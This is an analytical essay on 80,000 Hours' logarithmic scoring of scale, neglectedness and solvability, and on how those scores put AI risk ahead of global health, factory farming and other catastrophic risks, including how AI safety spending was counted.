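A cause usually contains many problems, and for this case Cotton-Barratt gave a different argument, which covers actual as well as expected progress. A research field might have ten problems that would cost $1 million each to solve, ten that would cost $10 million each and ten that would cost $100 million each, all equally valuable. Solving the first ten would cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending would solve about ten more problems, so returns to the field are roughly logarithmic.

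The argument requires that problems vary smoothly in difficulty over several factors of ten, that harder problems are neither more nor less valuable than easier ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If the easiest problems are also the most valuable, returns diminish faster than logarithmically. The order in which researchers tackle the problems matters less. Cotton-Barratt found roughly logarithmic returns both for researchers who know everything, who would start with the problems that offer the most benefit for their cost, and for researchers who know nothing, who might work on all the problems at once.

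He checked the second case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. On a logarithmic curve, the return on extra work should halve when the total rises from 1,000 units to 2,000. Instead, the return fell by a factor of only about 1.4, because few problems remained and researchers concentrated on them. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the slower decline was an artefact of the model, since real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

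Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, looked for the same pattern in real data, including drug approvals and experience curves, which show how costs fall as producers gain practice. But he warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. This is awkward for the framework because the most neglected fields are often just beginning.

### Adding scores instead of multiplying

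Problems differ so much that the raw numbers are awkward to handle. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming, according to 80,000 Hours. The organization therefore scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten and one point a factor of about three. Since log(A × B) = log A + log B, users add the scores instead of multiplying the factors.

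Scores for scale (importance) run from 0 to 16. These are some of the rows:

| Scale score | Cut in extinction risk | Increase in world economic output per year | Increase in income of the poorest 2 billion people | Healthy years saved per year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – | – | Remove all danger of pandemics and nuclear war |
| 14 | 1% | $100 trillion | $3 trillion | 1 billion | End extreme poverty |
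| 12 | 0.1% | $10 trillion | $300 billion | 100 million | Cure cancer |
| 8 | 0.001% | $100 billion | $3 billion | 1 million | End land-use restrictions in major US cities |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | $30 million | 10,000 | Identify all risky asteroids |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | $10 million | $300,000 | 100 | Save three lives |

Neglectedness runs from 0 to 12 and solvability (tractability) from 0 to 8:

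| Score | Neglectedness: direct spending per year | Neglectedness: full-time staff | Solvability: share of the problem that a doubling would solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer | – |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 | – |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100% |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 10% |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million | 0.01% |

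The invented disease scores 10 for scale, because it causes the loss of 10 million healthy years a year, and 6 for neglectedness. Doubling the resources spent on it would solve 5% of the problem, so it scores about 5.4 for solvability. The total is 21.4. According to 80,000 Hours, a total of 20 means that one extra person saves 100 healthy years annually, and a total of 24 means 10,000, so 21.4 means about 500. The original formula gives the same answer, since the neglectedness scores are based on counting one full-time worker as $100,000, and $100,000 at $200 per healthy year saves 500. 80,000 Hours regards these absolute figures as extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores only for comparing problems.

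When money and staff give different neglectedness scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one, because it shows where most of the resources are. By the article's table, a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 workers should therefore score 2, though the article's text gives it 4. 80,000 Hours also assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise, so few problems can score above 10.

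80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, which can make a problem look more neglected than it is. It gives the example of ageing, where most progress probably comes from general biomedical research and not from the few institutes that study ageing itself. 80,000 Hours corrects for this in the solvability score. Suppose $10 million a year goes directly to a problem and other work helps as much as another $90 million would. Doubling the direct spending then increases total effective effort by only 10%, so it solves much less of the problem than doubling all the work would. Someone who enters $10 million for neglectedness but bases solvability on doubling all the work will overestimate the value of an extra dollar about tenfold.

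Solvability is usually the hardest factor to score, because it requires a prediction. Health researchers can use the results of past spending on malaria or HIV. For problems that need a new invention, 80,000 Hours relies on judgement calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts. It treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to solving 10% of it for certain, so users can enter a chance of success from Cotton-Barratt's model as the share of the problem solved.

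The earlier example, with 6 percentage points per doubling, would score about 5.6. Greater uncertainty about the difficulty hardly lowers this score. The plausible range of difficulty would have to span about 30 orders of magnitude to bring it down to 4.

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another only if their totals differ by at least four points, which is a factor of 100. It considers a gap of three or less close. This threshold is sensible because errors accumulate when people add uncertain scores. If each score could easily be two points too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the total could easily be off by three or four. Some totals imply that one problem is 10,000 times more pressing than another, but 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the true differences are that large. A very high score may be a mistake, and work on a problem that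 seems unimportant may turn out to be useful in unforeseen ways. People choosing a career can also add up to four points for personal fit.

### How much is extinction risk worth in income and health?

Each row of the scale table equates very different benefits. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point counts the same as saving 1 billion healthy years annually, adding $100 trillion a year to world output, or adding $3 trillion to the incomes of the poorest 2 billion people. A healthy year is therefore worth $100,000 of world output or $3,000 of income for the poorest, so a dollar for someone in the poorest group counts about 33 times as much as a dollar of world output.

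80,000 Hours calls these rates "considered judgement calls" and doesn't fully explain how it reached them. It acknowledges that they are extremely uncertain and depend on what people value and how they think the world works. For example, some people think economic growth isn't good at all, because it may worsen climate change or speed up dangerous technologies. 80,000 Hours also warns that its choice of yardsticks doesn't fully reflect its current thinking.

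The rate for extinction risk affects the ranking of causes most. If the 8 billion people alive today have an average of 40 years left, cutting the risk by one percentage point saves them about 3 billion years of life in expectation. A programme that saved 1 billion healthy years annually would match that in just over three years. If the programme's benefits lasted for 30 years, the table would be valuing the cut in extinction risk at about ten times what it is worth to people alive today, so most of the value would have to come from future generations. Yet some longtermists would choose a far higher rate. With MacAskill and Pummer's figure of 10 million billion future people, a one-point cut would be worth 100 trillion lives. The gap is smaller than it looks, because 80,000 Hours hopes that its yardsticks for health and income also reflect long-run benefits, but the table gives no separate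 figure for these.

When a problem has effects in several columns, 80,000 Hours tells users to score it on the largest. For an existential risk that is usually the extinction column, so its ranking depends on the rate chosen for that column. Someone who thinks the rate is too high or too low by a factor of 100 would lower or raise the score of every existential risk by four points. Four points is also the gap 80,000 Hours requires before it is reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another.

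## What scores did AI risk receive, and what put it at the top?

80,000 Hours ranked AI risk first among ten problems in 2016, and by 2017 it had a score of 27 out of 36. A few years earlier, AI had been part of a broader cause, "global catastrophic risks", which came third. AI risk's later lead over global health comes mostly from neglectedness, while its lead over factory farming comes mainly from importance.

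### Third place as part of a broader cause

80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* applied Todd's checklist of December 2013 to eleven causes. Staff gave each cause marks out of five, where 5 meant "very high" compared with the other causes, 3 meant average and 1 meant low. These were the first six:

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation research | 5 | 4 | 5 |
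| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Research policy and infrastructure | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Global catastrophic risks included asteroids, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. 80,000 Hours took seriously the idea that some of the biggest risks would come from new technologies, such as synthetic biology and artificial general intelligence, but called this an unusual view.

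The cause got full marks for uncrowdedness because top foundations spent only 0.1% of their resources on it and people today tend to undervalue the interests of future generations. It got 4 for importance instead of 5 because 80,000 Hours wasn't sure that working directly on these risks was the best way to improve the long-run future. Tractability was its main weakness, because nobody knew which interventions would work and some might backfire. For example, research into the dangers of synthetic biology could help someone discover a dangerous use for it.

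80,000 Hours and its parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, worked on the two causes at the top of the list. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that this could bias its judgement, but said it had chosen this work because it already thought these causes were the most promising.

The marks didn't correspond to definite quantities, so multiplying them gives only a rough comparison. Global catastrophic risks come out slightly ahead, with a product of 40 to global health's 30. Global health scored lower on importance and uncrowdedness, but its full marks for tractability made up for most of the difference.

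80,000 Hours also described how the list might change for people with other values or other attitudes to evidence:

| Someone who... | might start the list with... |
|---|---|
| gives future generations less weight | promoting effective altruism, factory farming, global health, prioritisation research, immigration reform |
| thinks the future may well be bad | prioritisation research, promoting effective altruism, factory farming, improving decision-making, research policy |
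| doubts that faster technological or economic progress is good | prioritisation research, promoting effective altruism, **global catastrophic risks**, factory farming, improving decision-making |
| is sceptical about finding unusually good interventions | promoting effective altruism, prioritisation research, global health, immigration reform, factory farming |
| trusts common sense more | global health, promoting effective altruism, factory farming, biomedical research, prioritisation research |
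| trusts common sense less | prioritisation research, promoting effective altruism, **global catastrophic risks**, research policy, factory farming |
| wants to be confident of doing some good | promoting effective altruism, prioritisation research, global health, factory farming, research policy |

80,000 Hours found it reassuring that its top couple of causes still did well under these different assumptions. Promoting effective altruism came first or second every time. But global catastrophic risks kept third place on only two of the seven lists and dropped out of the top five on the others. People would rank these risks so highly only if they cared a lot about future generations, expected the future to be good, and were willing to act on uncertain evidence.

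### First place, with 27 points

AI risk had its own entry in the 2016 ranking. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, 80,000 Hours rated it over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, which ranked last of the ten problems. That is a gap of at least six points on the logarithmic scale. The only other problems in the "recommended" group were prioritisation research and promoting effective altruism.

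Assessing AI separately probably raised its score. The old category included asteroid tracking, which was largely complete for the asteroids that threaten civilisation, and nuclear weapons, where governments were already active. 80,000 Hours' *Why and how to work on nuclear security* (2016) notes that this attention is fortunate but makes it harder for one more person to influence the outcome. AI risk on its own was more neglected than the old category as a whole, which illustrates 80,000 Hours' own warning that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones.

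AI risk was already at the top when 80,000 Hours introduced its new definition of solvability in February 2017, so the definition didn't put it there. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) also announced a new yardstick that gave extra credit for economic growth in the developing world, which should have helped some competing problems.

The profile of AI risk that Wiblin wrote for 80,000 Hours, which American Security Today republished, gives these scores:

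| Factor | Score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scale (importance) | 15 / 16 | A 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 / 12 | $10 million of funding a year |
| Solvability (tractability) | 4 / 8 | Doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1% |

The total of 27 can be turned back into an estimate of what one more person would achieve. On the scale table, 14 points stand for a cut in extinction risk of one percentage point and 16 points for a cut of ten. A score of 15 therefore means about 3.2 percentage points, which is in the middle of the 1–10% range on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the effort would remove 1% of that, or 0.032 percentage points. A neglectedness score of 8 corresponds to about 100 full-time workers, so a doubling means 100 more people, and each one's share is

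> 3.2 percentage points × 1% ÷ 100 people ≈ 0.0003 percentage points

80,000 Hours' conversion table gives the same result. In the table, one extra person working on a problem reduces existential risk by 0.001 percentage points if the problem scores 28, and by 0.00001 percentage points if it scores 24. Each point changes the figure about threefold, so a score of 27 corresponds to about 0.0003 percentage points.

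A cut of 0.0003 percentage points is roughly a one in 300,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, each extra worker would save about 24,000 lives in expectation.

That figure depends on two assumptions. One is that a "serious catastrophe" is as bad as extinction. Wiblin estimated the risk of a serious catastrophe, but the scale table measures extinction risk or an equivalent loss of future value. If humanity could recover fully from half of the catastrophes, the scale score should be about half a point lower. The other assumption is about how long the doubling would have to last, since the profile gives no duration. If 100 extra people had to work for 30 years to reduce the risk by 1%, each would save about 800 lives per year of work. That is still a very large number, but it is 30 times smaller than if one year were enough.

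Wiblin based the profile on interviews with at least five people with relevant expertise, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's largest donors; and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI. Most of the people he names were already working on AI risk or funding that work, so they were more likely than other experts to think that the danger was real and that research would help. Wiblin also cited a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists. More than half of the 29 who replied thought there was a greater than 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2050. This was some evidence that the problem would arise within the century, but not evidence of how much doubling the research would help.

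### Why AI risk came out ahead of global health

In the table below, only the scores for AI risk and the neglectedness score for climate change are 80,000 Hours' own. The others are approximate scores, calculated by applying the rubric to estimates 80,000 Hours has published, some of them after 2017. They show roughly where the problems differ but don't reproduce the original ranking.

| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability |
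|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| Global health | 13 | −1 | 8 |
| Factory farming | 10–12 | 6–8 | about 4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 4 | no figure |
| Biological risks | no figure | 4 | no figure |
| Climate change | no figure | 2 | no figure |

80,000 Hours' *Global health* estimates that easily preventable diseases destroy 200–500 million years of healthy life annually in the least developed countries and India, which gives a scale score of about 13. It puts current spending there at around $300 billion a year. The neglectedness table stops at $100 billion, with a score of 0, and extending it to $300 billion gives −1.

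The solvability score is close to the maximum of 8. The profile reports that proven treatments, such as bednets for malaria and antibiotics for tuberculosis, can in most cases provide an extra year of healthy life for under $1,000. At $1,000 each, another $300 billion would buy 300 million healthy years, which is about the size of the whole problem. Costs would rise long before anyone had spent that much, but the framework is meant to measure the effect of the next dollar, and $1,000 per healthy year is a reasonable estimate of that.

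Global health's total is then about 20, and AI risk leads by seven points, or a factor of roughly 3,000. This is consistent with 80,000 Hours' 2016 finding of a more than thousandfold gap. AI risk scores two points higher on scale and nine higher on neglectedness, but four lower on solvability. Without the difference in neglectedness, global health would be two points ahead.

Global health was receiving about 30,000 times as much money as AI risk, but the old five-point scale could not show a difference that large. Global health scored 3 for uncrowdedness and global catastrophic risks scored 5. Once 80,000 Hours used a logarithmic scale, the funding gap could easily outweigh the much better evidence for health programmes.

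The scores for neglectedness and solvability both depend on a problem's current budget, so treating them as independent would be misleading. Global health scores 8 for solvability partly because doubling its budget means spending another $300 billion, whereas doubling the budget for AI risk takes only $10 million. It is clearer to combine the two factors into the share of a problem that a dollar solves. On these figures, that share is about 300 times as large for AI risk as for global health, which accounts for five points of AI risk's lead. The other two points come from scale.

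These five points depend heavily on the estimate that doubling the effort would reduce AI risk by 1%. If $10 million achieved nothing, it wouldn't matter how few people worked on the problem. Rachel Sadoff makes a related criticism in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*. Wiblin's profile pointed out that the world spent over 100 times as much on making AI more powerful as on making it safe, but Sadoff replies that this doesn't show that $9 million a year for safety was too little. Her criticism is fair, though the neglectedness score is based on the amount spent on AI risk, not on the ratio.

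Wiblin gave several reasons to think that more work would help. So few people had studied the problem that the easiest discoveries were probably still available, and recent research had already made it clearer how intelligent systems could go wrong. Even if useful research was not yet possible, people could build a community that would be ready when it was. Wiblin also accepted that the problem might be very hard, and that researchers might be studying methods that nobody would end up using.

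In the earlier example from Cotton-Barratt's model, each doubling of total spending added about six percentage points to the chance of success. Someone could be much more pessimistic than that about AI risk and still arrive at the 1% estimate. But the example assumed that the problem was solvable and had no deadline, and neither is certain for AI risk.

AI risk's lead over global health doesn't depend entirely on counting future generations. By the previous section's estimate, the scale table values a cut in extinction risk at about ten times what it is worth to people alive today. Someone who counts only those people should therefore take about two points off AI risk's score, leaving it at 25, still five points ahead.

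However, donors can choose health programmes that are better than average. 80,000 Hours reports that a few treatments provide a year of healthy life for less than $100, and a programme that cheap would score at least 22. That narrows the gap with AI risk to three points or less, which 80,000 Hours regards as a close call. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI risk, because it sets the best health programmes against average work on AI. Even so, a donor who gives little weight to future generations could reasonably use these scores and still choose bednets.

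### Why it came out ahead of factory farming

Looking for neglected problems led 80,000 Hours beyond global health before it turned to AI. Its *How to make a difference* explains that staff were first impressed by how much good people could do for the world's poorest, then wondered whether there were bigger and more neglected problems. They looked at factory farming, which affects around a trillion animals a year and receives about a thousandth as much funding as global health, and then began to consider future generations.

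Neglectedness explains much less of this last step, because factory farming was roughly as neglected as AI risk. OmariZi, an EA Forum user, asked why 80,000 Hours ranked AI so much higher when its short summaries seemed to rate the two problems similarly. The summaries rated the impact of work on AI as "very large" and the impact of work on factory farming as "large". They rated both problems as moderately tractable, and factory farming seemed slightly more neglected.

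Todd replied that the ranking was partly an overall judgement call, but that the numbers behind the summaries showed the main difference. By then, 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI at about 10% and annual funding at about $100 million. It estimated that ending factory farming would increase the future's expected value by 0.01–0.1%, and that $10–100 million a year was being spent on that problem. Todd concluded that 80,000 Hours rated the two problems similarly for neglectedness and solvability, but thought the scale of AI risk was 100 to 1,000 times larger.

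That difference is worth four to six points. On these later figures, it accounts for all of AI risk's advantage, since factory farming scores as high or higher on neglectedness. With the 2017 scores, AI risk would lead by three to five points on scale and by up to two more on neglectedness, because it then received only about $10 million a year.

The result depends on how 80,000 Hours measures importance. It judged both problems by their effect on the value of the whole future, and it doubted that ending factory farming would do much to improve the distant future. Preventing animal suffering in the next few decades counts for very little by this measure. The early list had made a similar judgement, giving factory farming 2 out of 5 for importance despite the huge number of animals involved.

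Someone who is mainly concerned about present suffering could get a different answer. According to the early list, farmers raise around 60 billion animals for food each year, most of them in factory farms. Suppose that sparing one animal this treatment is worth 1% as much as a year of healthy human life. Ending factory farming would then be worth up to 600 million healthy years annually, and its scale score would be about 13.6. AI risk would still score 15 on scale, but its lead would be only 1.4 points and would depend partly on the value of future generations. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and people disagree enormously about what it should be. 80,000 Hours later moved factory farming into its top group, as its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) explains.

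### Why it came out ahead of other catastrophic risks

Nuclear war and pandemics could also kill billions of people and affect all future generations. 80,000 Hours seems to have thought that these risks together were at least as large as AI risk when it drew up its scale table. It gave removing all danger of nuclear war and pandemics as an example of something worth 16 points, one more than AI risk received. The examples are only illustrations, but if this one is roughly right, scale can't explain why AI risk was ahead of the two combined.

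AI risk was well ahead on neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* estimates that the world spends billions of dollars a year on reducing these risks. Much of this money is not well targeted, so 80,000 Hours counts it as about $1 billion of well-directed spending. Its *Nuclear weapons* gives the same adjusted figure for nuclear security. Each problem therefore scores 4 for neglectedness, four points behind AI risk in 2017. Without the adjustment, these older fields would score even lower.

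80,000 Hours' later figures also put nuclear war far behind AI risk on scale. It cites estimates of 0.005–1% for the existential risk from nuclear war in the next 100 years. Its own best guess is around 0.01%, which corresponds to 10 points, compared with 15 for AI risk. The top of the range would give 14 points. 80,000 Hours also notes that philanthropists spend only about $30 million a year on nuclear security, so donors may find neglected opportunities even though the field as a whole is fairly crowded.

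People could use the same three factors and reach a different conclusion. In *Best problems to work on?*, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute plotted 80,000 Hours' scores on a three-dimensional chart and then gave his own views. He thought nuclear war was the most urgent existential risk to reduce, because it seemed the most likely at the time. He put biotechnology second and AI third for humanity as a whole. But he thought AI might come first for research groups like his own, which could reduce its neglect while working out how much priority it deserved. His ranking depends on how soon each danger might arrive and who is available to work on it, which the three scores don't measure directly.

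Climate change had even more funding. The EA Forum post *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* quotes 80,000 Hours' profile as of March 2020, which gave climate change 2 out of 12 for neglectedness. 80,000 Hours estimated that the world was probably spending $100 billion to $1,000 billion a year on the problem, but reduced this to an effective $10–100 billion because much of the spending would have happened anyway. AI risk was therefore six points ahead on this factor, meaning it had about a thousandth of the resources.

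The post argued that 80,000 Hours had underrated climate change and proposed a new total of 24, three points below AI risk's 2017 score. By 80,000 Hours' rule, that gap is too small to justify reasonable confidence that AI risk is more pressing.

### How much confidence the scores deserve

80,000 Hours told readers to take the total for any problem with "a lot of salt". It warned that different assumptions can greatly change the results and that an incomplete model may be more misleading than common sense. For these reasons, it also used other kinds of evidence in deciding which problems to recommend.

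The three scores for AI risk are uncertain to very different degrees. Wiblin reported that spending had been $3 million in 2015 and would be $9 million in 2017, so using the 2015 figure would have raised the neglectedness score by only about one point. The 1–10% range for the risk of catastrophe puts the scale score anywhere from 14 to 16, and people who think AI will never threaten humanity would score it far below 14. The solvability score could be off by even more, because nobody could directly measure how much doubling research would reduce the risk.

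The rubric also makes it difficult to express strong doubts about solvability. Its lowest score, 0, means that doubling the effort would solve 0.01% of the problem. Someone who thinks research on AI risk is almost useless could follow the instructions correctly, give the problem this score, and still reach a total of 23, ahead of global health at 20. To score the two equally, they would have to believe that doubling the effort would remove only about 0.0003% of the risk, and the table has no score for that.

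The table also has no negative scores for work that makes a problem worse. Wiblin warned that it is easy to do more harm than good in research on AI strategy and policy. For example, arguing that advanced AI would give a country an advantage over its rivals could encourage an arms race. A score of 4 for solvability therefore has to be an average over work that helps, achieves nothing or does harm. If the harmful work did slightly more damage than the useful work prevented, doubling the field would increase the risk, and its small size would be a good thing.

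## How was existing work on AI risk counted?

80,000 Hours counted only people and organisations that were deliberately trying to reduce AI risk. By that standard, the world spent $3 million on the problem in 2015 and would spend $9 million in 2017, with fewer than 100 people working on it. Based on these figures, 80,000 Hours gave AI risk 8 points out of 12 for neglectedness. Many other computer scientists were trying to make AI systems more reliable for their own reasons, and including their work could have lowered the score by two points or more.

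### Where the numbers came from

Until 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all the work on AI risk. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief survey published in 2015 by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), lists annual budgets of about $1 million for each. MIRI had raised $1,237,557 in 2014. The institute's figure came from a conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of its managers, who put its 2013 budget at about £700,000. The institute studied threats to humanity in general, so only part of its budget went to AI.

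Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, made the most detailed estimate of how spending grew from there. The last column of this table applies 80,000 Hours' rubric to his totals:

| Year | Spending on AI safety | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | 9.5 |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | 9.0 |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 8.4 |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | 8.0 |

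Wiblin's figure for 2015 matches Farquhar's. His $9 million for 2017 is slightly lower than Farquhar's forecast, which Farquhar called "a very loose guess", but the difference hardly affects the score. Before these estimates appeared, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) said only that funding was well under $10 million a year.

Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He included a project if its staff described it as AI safety work or if people in the field told him it was. When an organisation worked on AI safety only part of the time, he estimated the share from its list of projects. He counted technical research, strategy, ethics, outreach and rationality training. He left out near-term AI policy and anyone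 who worked on verifying, auditing or understanding AI systems for other reasons.

By 2016, more than 50 organisations had programmes that met this standard, but most were tiny. MIRI was the largest research group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had joined at the end of the year.

Farquhar had no budgets for safety work inside companies, so he assumed that each researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing. A researcher who left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would then add about ten times as much to the total as before, even if the work stayed the same. Several key researchers moved from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI, so the doubling of spending in 2016 overstates how much the work grew.

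Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on AI safety, which gives a neglectedness score of about 8. However, he reported that technical research had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. The score was therefore a better guide for a talented researcher than for a donor, because an extra dollar achieves little if there is nobody to hire. Wiblin still saw some funding gaps, especially at unconventional groups such as MIRI that couldn't get academic grants.

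### Dung beetles and other comparisons

Wiblin wrote that the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up AI development as on making AI safe, and 26,000 times as much on biomedical research. The second figure implies biomedical spending of about $234 billion a year.

The first figure was probably conservative. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* provisionally estimates that investors put about $5 billion into AI start-ups in 2016, more than 500 times Wiblin's $9 million. Start-ups don't spend all their money on research, and they may take several years to spend it. But the estimate also leaves out research spending by Google and other large companies.

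80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* sets AI safety beside a wider range of spending:

| Cause | Approximate spending per year |
|---|---|
| Research and development worldwide | $1.5 trillion |
| Luxury goods | $1.3 trillion |
| Climate change | over $300 billion |
| Nuclear security | $1–10 billion |
| Preventing extreme pandemics | $1 billion |
| AI safety research | $10 million |

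The same article reprints a well-known chart by Nick Bostrom. For *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom searched a database of academic papers for the phrases "dung beetle", "Star Trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction", and found the fewest papers for human extinction. He was complaining that academics wrote too little about extinction, but Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* treated this as a complaint about the amount of dung beetle research and criticized him as a little high-handed.

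The chart is weak evidence of neglect. A paper on nuclear winter or deadly viruses may be very useful for preventing extinction without containing the phrase "human extinction". Bostrom acknowledged in a note that a great deal of academic literature bears on individual existential risks. The chart also doesn't show how much work was done on AI in particular. Bostrom counted papers rather than funding, but 80,000 Hours claimed in its caption that existential risk research receives less funding than dung beetle research.

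### Direct and indirect effort

Farquhar and 80,000 Hours both decided what to count based on what people intended, so identical work can be counted in one case and left out in another. Suppose an engineer finds a way for an image-recognition system to detect when an image shows something unfamiliar. Her salary counts as spending on AI risk if she did the work with a grant for AI safety, but not if she did it to stop driverless cars from crashing in snow.

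Research on AI risk often overlapped with research that people had other reasons to do. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, two scientists who advised Open Philanthropy, suggested research on AI systems that can tell when they are likely to be wrong, cope with changes in their surroundings, and make decisions people can understand. According to Coefficient Giving, progress on these problems could reduce the risk of losing control of future AI. Companies also want reliable products, so some of this research would have happened even if nobody had worried about a catastrophe.

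There are good practical reasons to leave mainstream research out of the count. Farquhar found its relevance much harder to assess, and he couldn't easily get budget figures for it. Much of it may also do little to reduce the largest dangers. Bostrom warned that new money for existential risks might go mainly to minor ones that established disciplines could study with familiar methods. Someone worried about superintelligence may value a dollar spent on making today's image recognition more reliable at only a few cents.

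80,000 Hours tells users to allow for indirect effort in the solvability score, but it is unclear whether Wiblin did so for AI risk. He estimated that "a doubling of effort" would reduce the risk by around 1%, but he didn't specify whose effort.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that other research was as useful as another $90 million a year. If Wiblin meant doubling only the $10 million of direct spending, AI risk keeps its total score of 27. If he meant doubling all $100 million, its neglectedness score should be 6 and its total 25.

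### How should Musk's gift and OpenAI's pledges count?

In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial. This was about three times what the whole field spent that year. If Farquhar had counted the whole grant as 2015 spending, the neglectedness score for that year would have been about 7.8 instead of 9.0, and it would have risen again afterwards.

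He instead counted money in the year researchers spent it. He assumed that recipients of the institute's grants would spend nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. This is a better measure of how much work was going on, but it leaves out money already committed and not yet spent. A donor in 2015 who looked only at that year's spending would have missed a large increase that was certain to come.

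The institute also invited proposals on many topics besides human control of AI systems, including the job market, privacy and the legal liability of driverless cars. Counting every grant as work on AI risk would therefore make the problem look slightly less neglected than it was.

OpenAI is much harder to count. Donors had pledged $1 billion to it, over 100 times Wiblin's figure for annual spending on AI safety, and its stated goal was to make AI safe. Farquhar counted it as equivalent to only 0.5–1.5 full-time safety researchers. At $300,000 each, that comes to $150,000–$450,000 a year.

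Ignoring most of the pledges to OpenAI was reasonable, because donors might take many years to pay them and OpenAI was also developing more powerful AI. Someone who thinks faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely might even count part of its budget as making the problem worse. But someone who believed that safety and progress went together, and that a careful company at the frontier was the best protection, would count far more of the budget as safety spending. The right amount to count depends on a view about how to reduce AI risk, which a neglectedness score can't provide.

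A later count of academic papers shows how much the result depends on the definition of AI safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University had to write its own definition because no authoritative one existed, according to its *How we define AI safety tools*. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that the observatory found safety made up only 2% of AI research worldwide. For American authors, the share was 5% of 172,621 papers between 2017 and 2021, or roughly 1,700 papers a year. If each took one person a year to write, the broad field would have had about 17 times as many people as Wiblin's upper limit.

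The table below rescores AI risk under narrower and broader definitions of existing work, keeping the 2017 scores of 15 for scale and 4 for solvability. The third row assumes OpenAI would spend its $1 billion evenly over ten years.

| What counts as work on AI risk | Resources per year | Neglectedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical safety research only | about 20 people | 9.4 | 28.4 |
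| All direct effort (80,000 Hours) | about $10 million | 8 | 27 |
| Direct effort and all of OpenAI's pledges | about $110 million | 5.9 | 24.9 |
| All American papers on AI safety | about 1,700 people | 5.5 | 24.5 |

The figure of 20 people is 80,000 Hours' estimate of how many worked full-time on practical problems like those proposed as research topics in the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The bottom row is only a rough illustration, because it covers a slightly later period, when the field was larger, and many of the papers probably dealt with everyday failures that could never cause a catastrophe.

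Even on the broadest definition, AI risk scores more than four points higher than global health, which totals about 20. The totals in the broad rows may also be too low, because doubling a larger field should solve more of the problem, which would raise the solvability score. The definition matters more in comparisons with other catastrophic risks, whose scores are closer to that of AI risk.

### Where does the problem begin and end?

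The scale and neglectedness scores have to describe the same problem, but 80,000 Hours' scores for AI risk don't quite match. The scale score covers any serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence, which could include a war fought with AI weapons. The neglectedness score mostly counts people who were worried about superintelligence. Wiblin's profile named several think tanks and campaigns that worked on autonomous weapons and other near-term issues, but Farquhar's rules excluded them.

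Narrowing the problem to loss of control would make the scale and neglectedness scores more consistent. Open Philanthropy thought deliberate misuse might be as important as loss of control. If each accounted for half the risk, the scale score for loss of control alone would be about 14.4 instead of 15. The neglectedness score would stay around 8, since most of the direct effort went to loss of control. The total would fall by only 0.6 points, so this mismatch is minor.

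The estimate for pandemics depends much more on how the problem is defined. A note in 80,000 Hours' article on existential risks gives three estimates of the work on preventing pandemics. A fairly broad definition, which includes some spending that helps indirectly, gives $10 billion a year or more. Counting only targeted work gives about $1 billion. The narrowest definition covers only existential risk from engineered pandemics, and only "a handful of experts" specialise in that.

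80,000 Hours used the $1 billion figure, which gives pandemics a neglectedness score of 4. If the handful were ten people, the narrowest definition would give a score of 10, two points more than AI risk.

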